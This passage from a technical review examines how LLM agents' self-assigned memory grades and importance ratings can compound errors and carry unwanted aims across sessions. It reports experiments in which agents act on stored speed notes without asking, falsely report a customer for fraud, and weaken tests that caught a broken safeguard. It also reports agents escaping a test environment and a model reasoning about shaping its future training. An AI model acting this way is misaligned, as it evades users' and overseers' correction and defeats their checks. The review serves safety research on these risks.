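If the software ranks memories by grade, a wrong memory with a good grade reaches the prompt more often. Asadolahi and colleagues model this with a softmax rule, in which the chance of retrieving a memory is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$. Here $Q$ is the stored grade, from 0 to 1, and $T$ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the software favour high grades more strongly, and at a very low temperature the software retrieves only the top-graded memories.

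With honest grades, every wrong memory would have a grade of 0 and every right one a grade of 1. Now suppose the model gives each wrong memory a grade of $b$ instead. If the store holds $W$ wrong and $R$ right memories, the wrong ones' share of retrievals grows by this factor:

$$A = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + R\,e^{1/T})}{W e^{b/T} + R\,e^{1/T}}$$

Suppose an agent has 10 wrong and 90 right memories, with an inflation of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.25. Each right memory has a weight of $e^4$, or 54.6. Without inflation, each wrong memory has a weight of 1, so the ten together have 10 of the total weight of 4,924, or 0.2%. Inflation raises the weight of each wrong memory to $e^2$, or 7.39, and their combined share to 1.5%, about 7.3 times the share without inflation.

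The wrong memories' share of retrievals is still much less than 10%, their share of the store, so the inflated grades still prevent most retrievals of wrong memories. A simple right-or-wrong grade offers less protection, because any wrong memory the model accepts gets the full grade of 1. If the model accepted all ten wrong memories, they would get 10% of retrievals, about 49 times their share under accurate grades, and the grades would be useless for ranking.

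Grades can also affect how much the model trusts a memory. Even if the software ignores grades when it retrieves memories, it may show the grades to the model, which can then rely more on a memory marked correct. If the model gave a weight of 0.2 to a memory graded 0 and 0.6 to one graded 0.5, the same inflation would triple the influence of each wrong memory. In a system that used grades both to rank memories and to guide the model, the two effects would multiply to a factor of about 22 in this example.

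### Whether agents follow what they retrieve

A wrong memory does harm only if it changes what the agent does. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that agents often follow their records, producing output very similar to the recorded output when a new task closely resembles the one in a retrieved record. They studied agents that answer questions about health records, plan a car's path over the next few seconds, and identify attacks on internet-connected devices.

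An experiment compared two versions of the driving agent to measure the damage from mistakes in stored records. Both retrieved the same past tasks, but one saw the agent's own recorded paths and the other saw the correct paths. The first did worse from the start. The gap widened both when the software stored every attempt and when a language model decided which ones to store. When the software stored only paths close to the correct one, the gap gradually closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the correct paths.

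In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how individual wrong lessons affected an agent in simulated customer service for a shop. They selected tasks where the agent had retrieved a lesson that human annotators judged wrong. They ran these tasks with the original lesson, without it, and with a corrected version, for 60 runs each. The agent made the mistake in 50% of runs with the original lesson, 30% without it and 20% with the correction. Its success rate was 40% with the original lesson, 55% without it and 65% with the correction. The lesson therefore caused some of the mistakes, but the agent made many of them without it.

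How much an agent relies on a memory also depends on the memory's form. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the experience they gave to agents in tests with ten models and nine environments. The agents consistently depended on raw records of past work but often ignored or misread condensed versions. Xiong and colleagues observed copying with records of whole tasks, so the effect may be weaker for one-line notes such as the kitchen agent's.

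An agent sometimes keeps following its own account even when the task contradicts it. *Honest Lying* describes agents that write reflections after a failed attempt and read them before the next one. In 16 simulated household environments where the agent was stuck, none of its 121 reflections mentioned the object it was supposed to find, even though each attempt began with the correct task.

### How mistakes can feed on themselves

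If wrong memories cause new mistakes and the model accepts some of those as correct, the store can get steadily worse. Asadolahi and colleagues describe this with two equations. Let $p$ be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate is

$$e = e_0 + \kappa p$$

where $e_0$ is its error rate when none of the trusted memories are wrong, and $\kappa$, the coupling, measures how much wrong memories raise it. The grader accepts a share $\ell$ of wrong answers and a share $s$ of right ones. Among the newly accepted memories, the wrong share is

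$$q = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1 - e)\,s}$$

As new memories enter the store, $p$ moves towards $q$ and settles where the two are equal.

Suppose an agent has a base error rate of 40%, and its grader accepts 40% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. Out of 100 answers, the grader accepts 16 of the 40 wrong ones and 54 of the 60 right ones. The wrong share of accepted answers is 16 out of 70, or 23%, and without feedback it would stay there. With a coupling of 0.38, the value measured in a real agent, a store that is 23% wrong raises the error rate to 49%. About 30% of the next accepted memories are then wrong, which raises the error rate again, until the wrong share settles at about 33% and the agent gets about 53% of its tasks wrong. With a strong enough coupling, the wrong share keeps rising until every trusted memory is wrong.

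One agent made more errors when it was shown wrong past attempts that had been graded correct. It answered questions from BIRD, a benchmark of real databases, by turning each plain-English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. For each question, the software retrieved the four most similar past attempts, showed them to the model with their self-grades, and stored the new attempt with its own self-grade. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the four was a wrong attempt graded correct, and 61% wrong when all four were. The self-grader accepted 76% of wrong queries and 90% of right ones.

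With these measurements, the model predicts that 45% of trusted memories will be wrong, compared with 28% without feedback. The actual figure was 42%. Asadolahi and colleagues take this as confirmation that errors compound, but the 28% prediction depends heavily on the base error rate of 32%. The same agent without any memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the grader had accepted its answers at the same rates, 43% of the accepted answers would have been wrong even without feedback.

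The measured coupling may also be too high. Questions that resemble ones the agent got wrong are likely to be hard too, so wrong memories and new mistakes would occur together even if neither caused the other. The slope stayed positive within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, which rules out part of this explanation. But when the researchers recalculated the slope using the eight most similar memories instead of four, it rose to 0.44, although the agent had seen only four of them. Memories the agent never read can't have misled it, so some of the slope probably reflects the shared difficulty of similar questions.

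### Why a second opinion often failed

Rescaling the grades can't repair a store like this. If a correct memory and an incorrect one both have a grade of 1, any formula that uses only the grade will give them the same result. Telling them apart requires other evidence, and another model's opinion is an obvious candidate.

According to Asadolahi and colleagues, a useful second opinion needs to track the truth and to make different mistakes from the original grader. Let $b$ be the self-grade's error on a memory. They split the second opinion's error into $\beta b$, which repeats the self-grade's error, and a remainder $\eta$, which is uncorrelated with it. If the software moves each stored grade towards the second opinion by the best possible amount, the share of the variance in $b$ that it removes is

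$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(b)}{(1-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(b) + \text{Var}(\eta)}$$

If $b$ and $\eta$ have the same variance, a judge that repeats none of the error removes 50% of the variance. A judge that repeats half of it removes 20%, and one that repeats all of it removes none. The researchers call independence a necessary condition for correction, but under their formula a judge that repeats part of the error can still help a little.

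The researchers tested several judges on the store of 300 memories, allowing each judge only to lower grades. They measured how much the correlation between grades and correctness changed from its initial 0.22.

| Source of the second opinion | Correlation of its errors with self-grade errors | Correlation with truth | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering again | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
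| Same model, told to be adversarial | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

The larger GPT models matched the truth more closely than the smallest one, but their errors also resembled the original grader's more closely. Averaging the three judges didn't help much because the two strongest tended to make the same mistakes (their errors had a correlation of 0.69). When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even a combination fitted with the answer key reached a correlation of 0.42 with the truth.

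*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports the same weakness in a larger panel and estimates that nine language-model judges provided as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

Panels can work when the judges have better evidence. In Zhu and colleagues' system, two different models each attempted a task twice, and a third model drew lessons from the four attempts. The first two then reviewed each lesson with access to all the attempts, the task's rules and the feedback from its tools. The system kept only lessons that both approved. Of those, 96.5% were correct, compared with 80.0% when the researchers kept the same number at random. But the reviewers also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

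The reviewers' mistakes were close to independent. One accepted 40% of the wrong lessons and the other accepted 32%, so if their mistakes were fully independent, about 13% of the wrong lessons would have passed both reviewers. The actual figure was 12%. Their task was also easier than the GPT judges', since four-fifths of the lessons were correct. The experiment doesn't separate the value of using two models from the value of the evidence they shared.

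For the factual questions, the most useful evidence came from outside the models. A verifier that used retrieved information had a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, and its errors were almost unrelated to the self-grades. It lowered the grades of 123 wrong memories and none of the 15 correct ones. Lowering 123 grades at random would have included about 13 of the correct ones. Factual questions suit this method especially well because a document may contain the answer.

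Xiong and colleagues also found that the quality of the check matters when software decides which attempts to store. In one setup, a language model judged each attempt. In the other, the software compared the attempt with the known answer or, for the driving agent, with the correct path. They then added a rule that deleted a record after several uses if the tasks that used it had gone badly on average, as judged by the same kind of check. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

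| Agent | Model's verdict | Model's verdict, with deletion | Known answer | Known answer, with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 31.35 | 32.04 | 38.89 | 42.65 |
| Driving | 37.04 | 34.02 | 50.94 | 51.81 |
| Device attacks | 60.67 | 53.08 | 63.33 | 67.67 |

Checking against known answers helped all three agents, and the health-records agent did better with the 1,012 records stored this way than with the 1,881 stored using the model's verdict. The deletion rule helped every agent when it used the true results, but made two of the three worse when it used the model's verdict. Later tasks can therefore show which memories are useful, as long as their results are measured reliably. A deployed agent usually has no answer key, so the last two columns are more of a target than a setup a builder can copy directly.

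### Correcting grades without an answer key

Asadolahi and colleagues' correction method, LUCID, looks for signs of failure that the database agent can detect without the answer. It changes a memory's grade from correct to wrong in any of these cases:

- the query crashes, times out or gives different results when run twice
- the query returns nothing for a question that should have an answer
- the query filters on a name or similar text that does not appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an old memory.

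These checks miss many wrong queries, but 90% of the 649 memories they flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all memories. How accurate the flags need to be depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If lowering a wrong memory's grade gains $g$ and lowering a right one's grade loses $h$, lowering the grades of flagged memories helps on average when the share of correct flags exceeds $h/(g+h)$. That threshold is 50% if $g$ and $h$ are equal, and 80% if $h$ is four times $g$.

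The researchers ran the agent with corrected grades and with ordinary self-grades on all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, in two random orders. They compared both with an agent that had no memory. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Agent | First order | Second order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
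| Memory with corrected grades | 55.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 |

LUCID does not edit the text of memories, and the software retrieved them by similarity in both versions, so changing the grades was enough to change the results. This is stronger evidence for the trust effect than the measured coupling. LUCID improved on ordinary self-grades by 1.9 points in the first order (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the second (2.1 to 5.6). These intervals account for variation among questions, but two runs are too few to show how much the results vary between runs.

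Inflated grades reduced the benefit of memory in this experiment, but self-graded memory still beat no memory by 1.6 points, or about 25 questions, even though 42% of the memories the model marked as correct were wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues give no confidence interval for the 1.6 points. Zhu and colleagues found an even smaller benefit on new customer-service tasks, where an agent that stored its own reflections without review scored 76.5%, compared with 76.4% for one without memory.

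Differences of this size can disappear when the order of tasks changes. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated tests of a web-browsing agent that writes lessons after each task. In the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easier tasks, memory raised the agent's success rate by 1.5 points, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). In shuffled orders, memory lowered the rate by 4.5 points. Inflated grades can't explain the loss, because the software gave the model the true result of each task. Even with correct grades, some of the stored lessons were not useful because they recommended tools that the agent did not have.

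### From correctness to importance

These experiments measured whether models can tell when their answers are correct, so the results apply to importance ratings only by analogy. An answer to a factual question is already right or wrong when the model grades it, whereas a note's importance depends on how useful it is in later sessions. An incorrect note can also be more important than a correct one. The kitchen agent's faulty comparison of quotes could be important if it served as a warning about delivery costs, while its note that the tile shop's website was down at noon is correct but nearly useless.

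The retrieval effect carries over most easily because a higher importance rating also moves a memory up the ranking, though the size of the effect depends on the formula. The trust effect would require the software to show the model the rating. Park and colleagues' formula uses importance to choose memories, which doesn't require the model to see the rating.

Feedback is the least certain part of the analogy. An agent that copies a faulty method is likely to produce another faulty answer. Recalling an overrated note about worktops may lead it to write more notes about worktops, but it need not overrate those too. None of these experiments measured whether recalling overrated notes makes an agent overrate new ones.

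A developer could test the effects of inflated ratings by giving two copies of an agent the same memory store and the same series of tasks. In one copy, the developer would lower the ratings of notes that earlier tasks had shown to be overrated. If that copy recalled more of the notes it needed than the other copy did, the inflated ratings had been harming recall. If it also gave lower ratings to new notes of similar usefulness, the old inflated ratings had been raising the new ones.

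## Whether an unwanted aim could last through importance ratings

Suppose the couple tell the kitchen agent on Monday to hurry with the worktop order because the discount ends on Friday. The agent writes "The couple want speed above all" and rates the note 9. On Wednesday, a new session retrieves the note and orders the epoxy resin without considering the owner's rash. It then writes "Ordered the resin at once, as the couple prefer" and rates that note 9 too. The agent now hurries with every task, although the couple asked it to hurry only with the worktop order.

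For an unwanted aim to last in this way, four things have to happen:

1. The aim arises during a session, and the agent writes it down.
2. The model gives high ratings to memories that serve the aim.
3. Later sessions retrieve those memories because of their ratings.
4. Those sessions adopt the aim and give high ratings to new memories that serve it.

There is good evidence that agents write down aims nobody intended and that later sessions act on those aims. A non-exhaustive search found no experiments on the steps that depend on importance ratings.

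The steps don't have to succeed every time, because a note that one session ignores may still be in the store for the next. A rough calculation shows where the rating comes in. The average number of new notes that one note leads to is

$$N = L\,p\,a\,k$$

where $L$ is how many sessions the note stays in the store, $p$ is the chance that a session retrieves it, $a$ is the chance that a session adopts the aim after reading it, and $k$ is how many equally high-rated notes for the aim such a session then writes. If $N$ is above 1, the notes multiply until they run out of room in the prompt. If it is below 1, they die out. With invented values of 20 sessions, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, $N$ is 0.8 and the aim fades. If a higher rating doubled the chance of retrieval, $N$ would be 1.6 and the aim would spread. In a system that deletes low-rated notes, a high rating would also increase $L$. But the rating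 has no direct effect on $a$, which depends on how the next session responds to what it reads.

### How an unwanted aim gets into a note

The kitchen example closely follows an experiment in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), in which five Claude models did small coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date file, for a user who said "you should prioritize speed here". A judge model classified between 77% and 99% of each model's notes as recording a standing goal. Only 32 of the 575 notes tied the request to the task it came with.

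Liang and colleagues describe this as a change of scope. Suppose acting at once is right in one situation, $c_0$, and harmful everywhere else. An agent that follows its notes exactly does no harm if the note includes that condition. If the note leaves it out, the agent does harm whenever the next situation, $x$, is not $c_0$, which has probability $P(x \neq c_0)$. If one in ten of the couple's orders is urgent, the kitchen agent would wrongly hurry the other nine. An agent can also apply a note too broadly even if the note states the condition.

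Each of these aims began as a reasonable request, and nobody introduced them deliberately. The experiment therefore shows how an agent can acquire an aim its user would reject, although "always be quick" is much less serious than scheming.

### Whether later sessions act on it

Liang and colleagues then gave the notes to new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a change to a payment system. On tasks where the agent should have asked the user first, notes about speed led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to act without asking in more than half of the episodes, compared with less than 1% without memory.

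Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested more serious aims. In the first of two sessions, a system prompt gave the agent an aim that its operator would not want, but the agent lacked the tool, permission or occasion to act on it. The second session had a neutral prompt, an unrelated request and the missing opportunity. Only the memory carried over. In one of the 20 scenarios, the unwanted action was reporting an innocent bank customer for fraud. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 7 of 8 runs when the first session had the unwanted aim, and in none of 8 when it did not.

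When the first prompt stated the aim explicitly, the second session carried it out in 58% of runs, averaged over ten models. The rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt described only what the agent valued, with no goal or instruction to pass anything on, the average was 18%. With a neutral first prompt, no second session pursued the aim.

These figures show that notes can carry an aim into an otherwise well-behaved session, but they don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. Das and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour, and did not test aims that a model had acquired in training. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* proposes testing models for the general tendency, which it defines as a previously aligned model continuing misaligned behaviour during deployment.

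Das and colleagues cite a similar incident outside such experiments. In July 2026, they report, agents in cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at the company Hugging Face. Agents left notes that agents in later, separate runs read and built on. The agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks, so the notes spread an unwanted method more than an unwanted aim.

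### The steps that depend on ratings

Neither experiment used importance scores. The software loaded all the notes into every later session, which amounts to setting $p$ to 1. In one variant, the software did not load the notes automatically, so the second session had to come across them. The aim carried over in 11% of those runs, compared with 71% for the same models and scenarios with automatic loading. Finding the note was the main obstacle. A high importance rating could help by moving the note up the ranking, but nobody has tested this.

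It is also unknown whether models would rate such notes highly. The test with swapped goals would help answer this if it used the notes from these experiments as its events.

The evidence on renewal, where a later session writes and favours new notes for the same aim, is indirect. In ten combinations of model and scenario, Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first and last sessions. The memory grew substantially in eight of these, and in five of the eight the last session still acted on the aim almost as often as if the researchers had planted the note themselves. But the sessions in between could add notes but not delete them, so the original note would have survived even without renewal.

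In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents kept a note while repairing outdated software tests. They then met correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes altered these tests so that they no longer caught the fault. It did this in 3% of runs without memory, 54% after one repair session and 82% after ten. The habit grew stronger with repetition, but every repair session gave the agent a new and legitimate reason to keep it. A self-sustaining aim would have to grow without such reasons. Self-grades can compound in roughly this way, but no experiment has shown that importance ratings do.

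### Safety as memories accumulate

One study does include the generative-agents design, with its importance ratings. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent becomes less safe as ordinary memories accumulate. Counting mistakes over time can't answer this, because the work may also change. For example, an agent handling an Enron employee's emails made more mistakes as the company approached collapse, but so did an agent with no memory.

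The researchers therefore kept the test questions fixed. They built up each agent's memory from a stream of emails and other office messages, paused every 200 interactions, and asked the same 40 questions. The answers did not enter the memory. For each question they also generated an answer without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to something the agent had retrieved. Their measure is

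$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{\text{questions with a memory-induced violation}}{\text{all questions}}$$

for memory design $a$ after $\ell$ interactions.

The study compared eight designs on real Enron mailboxes and on two artificial streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. On the artificial streams, designs that searched widely through old memories, including the generative-agents one, reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5, or 12 to 20 of the 40 questions. A design that kept only the latest messages mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates were lower on the Enron mailboxes, but the pattern was the same. Shuffling the messages changed the size of the effect for some designs but did not remove the upward trend, so the store's contents mattered more than the order in which the messages arrived.

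The reported rates are probably overestimates. A person checked 855 pairs of answers in which the automated judge had flagged 161 memory-induced violations, and found that only 81 were real. On the registrar data, fewer than a third of the flagged violations were real. The researchers also chose some questions because at least one design had already failed on them, although randomly chosen questions showed the same trend at lower rates. They argue that the trend is real because the judge's errors do not depend on the size of the store. This is less certain for one common error, mistaking a person's own data for someone else's, because a fuller store gives the judge more chances to make it.

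The generative-agents design had the fastest rise on the medical data. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute this to its wide searches and heavy use of summaries, which can merge facts about different patients. But the design scored only 0.15 in their retrieval logs, on a scale where 1 means the agent retrieves mostly summaries, so summaries may explain little of the rise. They did not test the design without its importance term, so it is unclear whether the ratings made the problem worse, reduced it or had no effect.

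Most of the violations also had nothing to do with aims. Typical ones were giving one patient's details to another or repeating an outdated fact. The study is good evidence that this type of memory can make an agent less safe without an attacker, but it does not test whether an aim can renew itself.

### Three sources of an unwanted aim

How much the ratings matter depends on where the aim comes from. An aim that training has built into the weights can last without the memory store, although memory could help the agent pursue it, for example by preserving a half-finished plan. Running the same task with and without the store is therefore a useful check. If the unwanted behaviour appears in both runs, it doesn't depend on the store.

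An aim that the agent picked up from context, such as the kitchen agent's hurry, reappears in a later session only if the agent retrieves the note or something else prompts the aim again. The importance score therefore matters most for aims of this kind.

Several researchers have argued that serious misalignment could begin this way, after a model has passed its safety tests. Herd (2025) points out in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that an agent that learns on the job will store beliefs as well as skills. It might learn which folder a report belongs in, but it might also conclude that AI agents are a type of person, which could change what it tries to do. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if each modification selects for apparent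 alignment, though they do not think this always holds.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* adds a reason why the most worrying aims might last longest. An agent with a long-term aim has a motive to make later sessions share it, so an aim that was rare at first could become common through a shared memory. Tests before release might miss this because months of selection among an agent's memories are hard to simulate. The post called the risk speculative and had no clear examples. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls spread during deployment the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time. Its main example is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X, which involved spread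 through public posts rather than a scored memory.

A reader commenting on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* objected that selection among written memories is weaker and more benign than selection in training. The reader expected memories with quick benefits to outcompete those with delayed benefits, so that sloppy work and cheating would spread before any wish for power did. A reply argued that work done in deployment has lasting effects, which gives an agent more reason to think about its successors. So far the experiments fit the objection better. The aims that arose from ordinary use in Liang and colleagues' study were shortcuts, while the more ambitious aims in Das and colleagues' study came from the researchers' prompts.

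The remaining possibility is that a model deliberately overrates memories that serve its aim. To do so, it would have to know that its ratings affect what later sessions see, and care about what those sessions do. The prompt that Park and colleagues published does not describe how the software uses the rating, although a model might recognise such a well-known prompt from its training data.

In a related setting, there is some evidence that a current model thinks about its own future. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety lab Apollo Research, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons that its outputs might become training data and so make certain behaviour more likely in later models. They did not try to elicit this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training or future models. Their best guess is that it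 developed from reasoning about how to earn rewards during training. The goals that GLM-5.3 protected seemed to be ones it believed its developers wanted, but a model could use the same reasoning to preserve goals its developers would reject.

This finding concerns training, not memory stores. It makes deliberate overrating somewhat easier to imagine, because the model considered the effects of its actions beyond the current episode without being asked to. It does not show that GLM-5.3 or any other model has ever chosen an importance rating because of its later effects.

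### Objections to the argument

**Relevance and recency often outweigh importance.** This objection is strong for systems that give importance a small weight. A note about a general aim may not resemble any particular request, so it depends on a high importance rating to reach the prompt. Suppose the note about speed has a scaled importance of 1, a recency of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.2. With equal weights, it scores 2.1 and ranks above memory B, the user's correction from the earlier example, which scores 1.873. If importance has a weight of only 0.15, LangChain's default, and the other terms count in full, the note scores 1.25 and B scores about 1.66. Under equal weights, however, each retrieval also resets the note's recency, which raises its later scores.

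Many scorers are given one memory and no information about the agent's goal, but a note's wording can still raise its rating. Liang and colleagues found that most notes turned a single permission into a rule for future sessions, such as that a user "does not want to be asked for confirmation". A scorer using a prompt like the one in SF-AMS, which favours lasting facts about the user, would probably rate such a rule above an accurate note about one hurried order. The error would then raise the note's score even though the scorer had no information about the agent's goals. Nobody has tested this either.

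Memories are readable text, so a developer can search a memory store for suspicious notes, which is much easier than finding an aim in a model's weights. But reading the notes is not enough. Liang and colleagues had a judge rate how broadly each note applied, and these ratings did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely. When Das and colleagues had a model screen each note before it entered the store, the share of runs in which the aim carried over fell from 58% to 27%. Checking a memory alongside the request that retrieved it also helps. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study, a monitor that did this caught 97% of violations on the medical data and 98% on the registrar data before the agent answered, but it also raised many false alarms.

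**An unwanted aim competes for space in memory with assigned tasks and facts about the user.** It should, since one purpose of memory is to keep an agent on its assigned task. *From Storage to Experience* notes that agents drift during long tasks and that storing explicit goals reduces the drift. In one of Das and colleagues' long tests, the agent in the second session acted on the unwanted aim less often as about 59 kilobytes of unrelated notes buried it. But other notes kept their effect in stores of similar size. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the opposite of crowding out in agents that read their memory directly from files. These agents had stored a routine that exposed passwords or similar secrets, and they followed it more often as the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes. Competition should be tougher when only five notes fit into the prompt, and the ratings would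 then help decide which five.

Later sessions may reject an old note, as some did in Das and colleagues' long tests. In one test, the agent recognised the stored instruction as malicious in the eleventh intermediate session and wrote a warning not to follow it. In another, the agent checked the instruction against its surroundings in the first session and flagged it as suspect. Both aims were among the most harmful in that experiment. In the two-session tests with an explicit aim, 48% of runs with clearly harmful aims succeeded, compared with 68% for aims that were undesirable mainly because of their context. Rejection is therefore least reliable for mild aims such as the kitchen agent's hurry, which look like ordinary preferences.

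A warning also has to appear in the sessions where it is needed. Das and colleagues' software loaded every note, so the warning always appeared beside the instruction it was about. In a system that ranks notes by importance, an agent that rejected an aim in one session could write a warning, rate it 5, and leave the original note's rating at 9. A later session might then retrieve the instruction without the warning.

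## Choosing what should assign the score

A model that rates each note only once, when writing it, has to predict what later sessions will need, and its current goal may influence that prediction. A builder can instead update scores as evidence comes in, train a scorer on later tasks, hide the agent's goals from the scorer, or make some decisions without using the score.

### Scores that change with use

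Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes keeping two running totals for every memory. After each task, the software divides one point of credit among the memories that were in the prompt. It adds each memory's share to that memory's success total $S$ if the task succeeded and to its failure total $F$ if the task failed. The score, which Simsek calls Memory Worth, is

$$MW = \frac{S}{S + F}$$

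A memory that the agent has never retrieved has a score of 0.5.

Suppose a company's support assistant has a note that refunds arrive within five days. Its prompt always holds five notes, so each gets 0.2 points per request. The assistant resolves 8 of the first 10 requests for which it retrieves the note, so the note has 1.6 points for successes, 0.4 for failures, and a score of 0.8. Then the company changes its bank, refunds start to take ten days, and the assistant resolves only 4 of the next 20 requests. The totals are now 2.4 and 3.6, and the score is 0.4. It takes one more failure, the 17th since the change, to lower the score to 0.39, just below the threshold that Simsek uses for a low-value memory.

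The totals also show how much evidence supports a score. A score of 0.8 from 100 uses is more reliable than the same score from 10, and Simsek's scheme gives no verdict on a memory retrieved fewer than ten times. A warning about a rare event, such as the note about epoxy, might never be retrieved that often.

In a simulation with 100 artificial memories of known usefulness, the rank correlation between score and usefulness reached 0.66 after 2,000 tasks and 0.89 after 10,000. The conditions were close to ideal, because the software retrieved memories at random and every retrieved memory affected the chance of success. When Simsek made some of the best memories come up only on hard tasks, the correlation fell to −0.33, worse than a random ranking. Using only the results from hard tasks raised it to 0.14. In another test, a nearly useless memory always appeared beside a very useful one, and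 both scored 0.49. Their scores separated clearly only when the useful memory appeared alone in about 30% of tasks.

Similarity search produces such pairs by itself. In a test with real sentences, a note on reversing a Python list and a note on general list methods both scored 0.77, though the second didn't help with reversing a list. But an outdated fact about Czechoslovakia correctly fell to 0.17. The method is easy to run if the developer has a reliable record of which tasks succeeded, but that record is hard to get.

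*MEMOIR* doesn't need a record of success. It raises a memory's importance $w$ when the memory's words appear in the agent's answer:

$$w \leftarrow \min(1,\; w + 0.3\,\tau\,d)$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of the memory's words that appear in the answer, and $d$ is 1 / (rank + 1), which gives less credit to memories further down the retrieved list. A memory with a rank of 1, an importance of 0.20 and 60% of its words in the answer gains 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, so its importance becomes 0.29. The software skips the update if the model's average confidence in the words of its answer is below 0.80.

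Importance that grows with use favours whatever the agent happened to retrieve first. To counter this, *MEMOIR* adds a bonus for neglected memories:

$$b = 0.05\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+t)}{1+n}}$$

After $t$ = 1,000 questions, a memory the agent has never retrieved ($n$ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.13, and one it has retrieved 20 times gets 0.03.

Without scores based on use, the retriever found 58.82% of the supporting memories in its top five results on 1,905 questions from LoCoMo. The scores alone added 0.42 points, which was not statistically significant. Adding the bonus and the confidence check raised the gain to 1.50 points (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.59), and to 7.17 points on questions that required several memories. The full retriever beat plain similarity search by 11.92 points, but most of that gain came from parts other than the use-based scoring. Each update takes about 7 milliseconds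 and doesn't require a call to a language model.

Counting shared words favours notes that the agent repeats, whether or not the notes are right. If the agent follows the note "The couple want speed above all" and mentions speed in its answer, the note gains importance. A warning that stops the agent from ordering epoxy may gain none, because the order may share no words with it. The agent grades itself in the confidence check, so a confident mistake can pass.

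*MEMOIR*'s importance score never falls. In a variant where importance faded with age, the share of evidence the retriever found for questions that required several memories dropped by 5.92 points, because a fact can go unused for many sessions before the agent needs it. Deletion was worse still, with auditors judging that information was lost in 64% of 404 pruning operations in one test and 84% of 174 in another. Scores based on use are therefore better suited to ranking memories than to deleting them.

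### Scores learned from later tasks

A developer with records of past sessions can look for the features that needed memories had in common. Chen and Cheng score a memory $m$ by a weighted sum of seven factors:

$$V(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\, f_i(m)$$

The factors are emotional intensity, relevance to the goal, fit with a set of values, relevance to the user, usefulness for the task, reliability and past use. A program starts by weighting them equally, then changes the weights at random and keeps a change if more of the needed memories survive deletion.

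The table gives the percentage of needed turns that survived in their deletion experiment, which kept 30% of each chat history. The goal factor measured similarity to the later question in the first results column and to the current session's topic in the second.

| Ranking | Later question known | Later question unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 99.3 | 77.0 |
| Equal weights | 93.9 | 65.7 |
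| Relevance to the user only | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Newest first | – | 36.8 |
| Random | – | 30.0 |

Learned weights helped in the second, realistic case, but the program still deleted almost a quarter of the needed turns. A small neural network that used the same factors did no better, at 77.3%, and the simpler formula has weights that a developer can read.

When the question was unknown, the learned weights were 0.64 for reliability, 0.55 for emotional intensity, 0.23 for relevance to the user and 0 for relevance to the goal. The program used the session's topic as a stand-in for the goal, so the zero weight doesn't show that goals are irrelevant. The reliability factor was a simple rule that ranked users' statements above the model's. In the kitchen example, it would rank an owner's "epoxy gives me a rash" above the agent's own conclusion that the couple want speed. It would also rank a user's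 passing remark above a result the agent had carefully checked.

Chen and Cheng set the other three factors, including usefulness for the task, to 0 throughout because those factors need a language model, a profile of values or access logs. The experiment ran on one ordinary processor. A developer's main work would be labelling which memories past sessions needed. Chen and Cheng measured which turns survived but did not test whether an agent then gave better answers.

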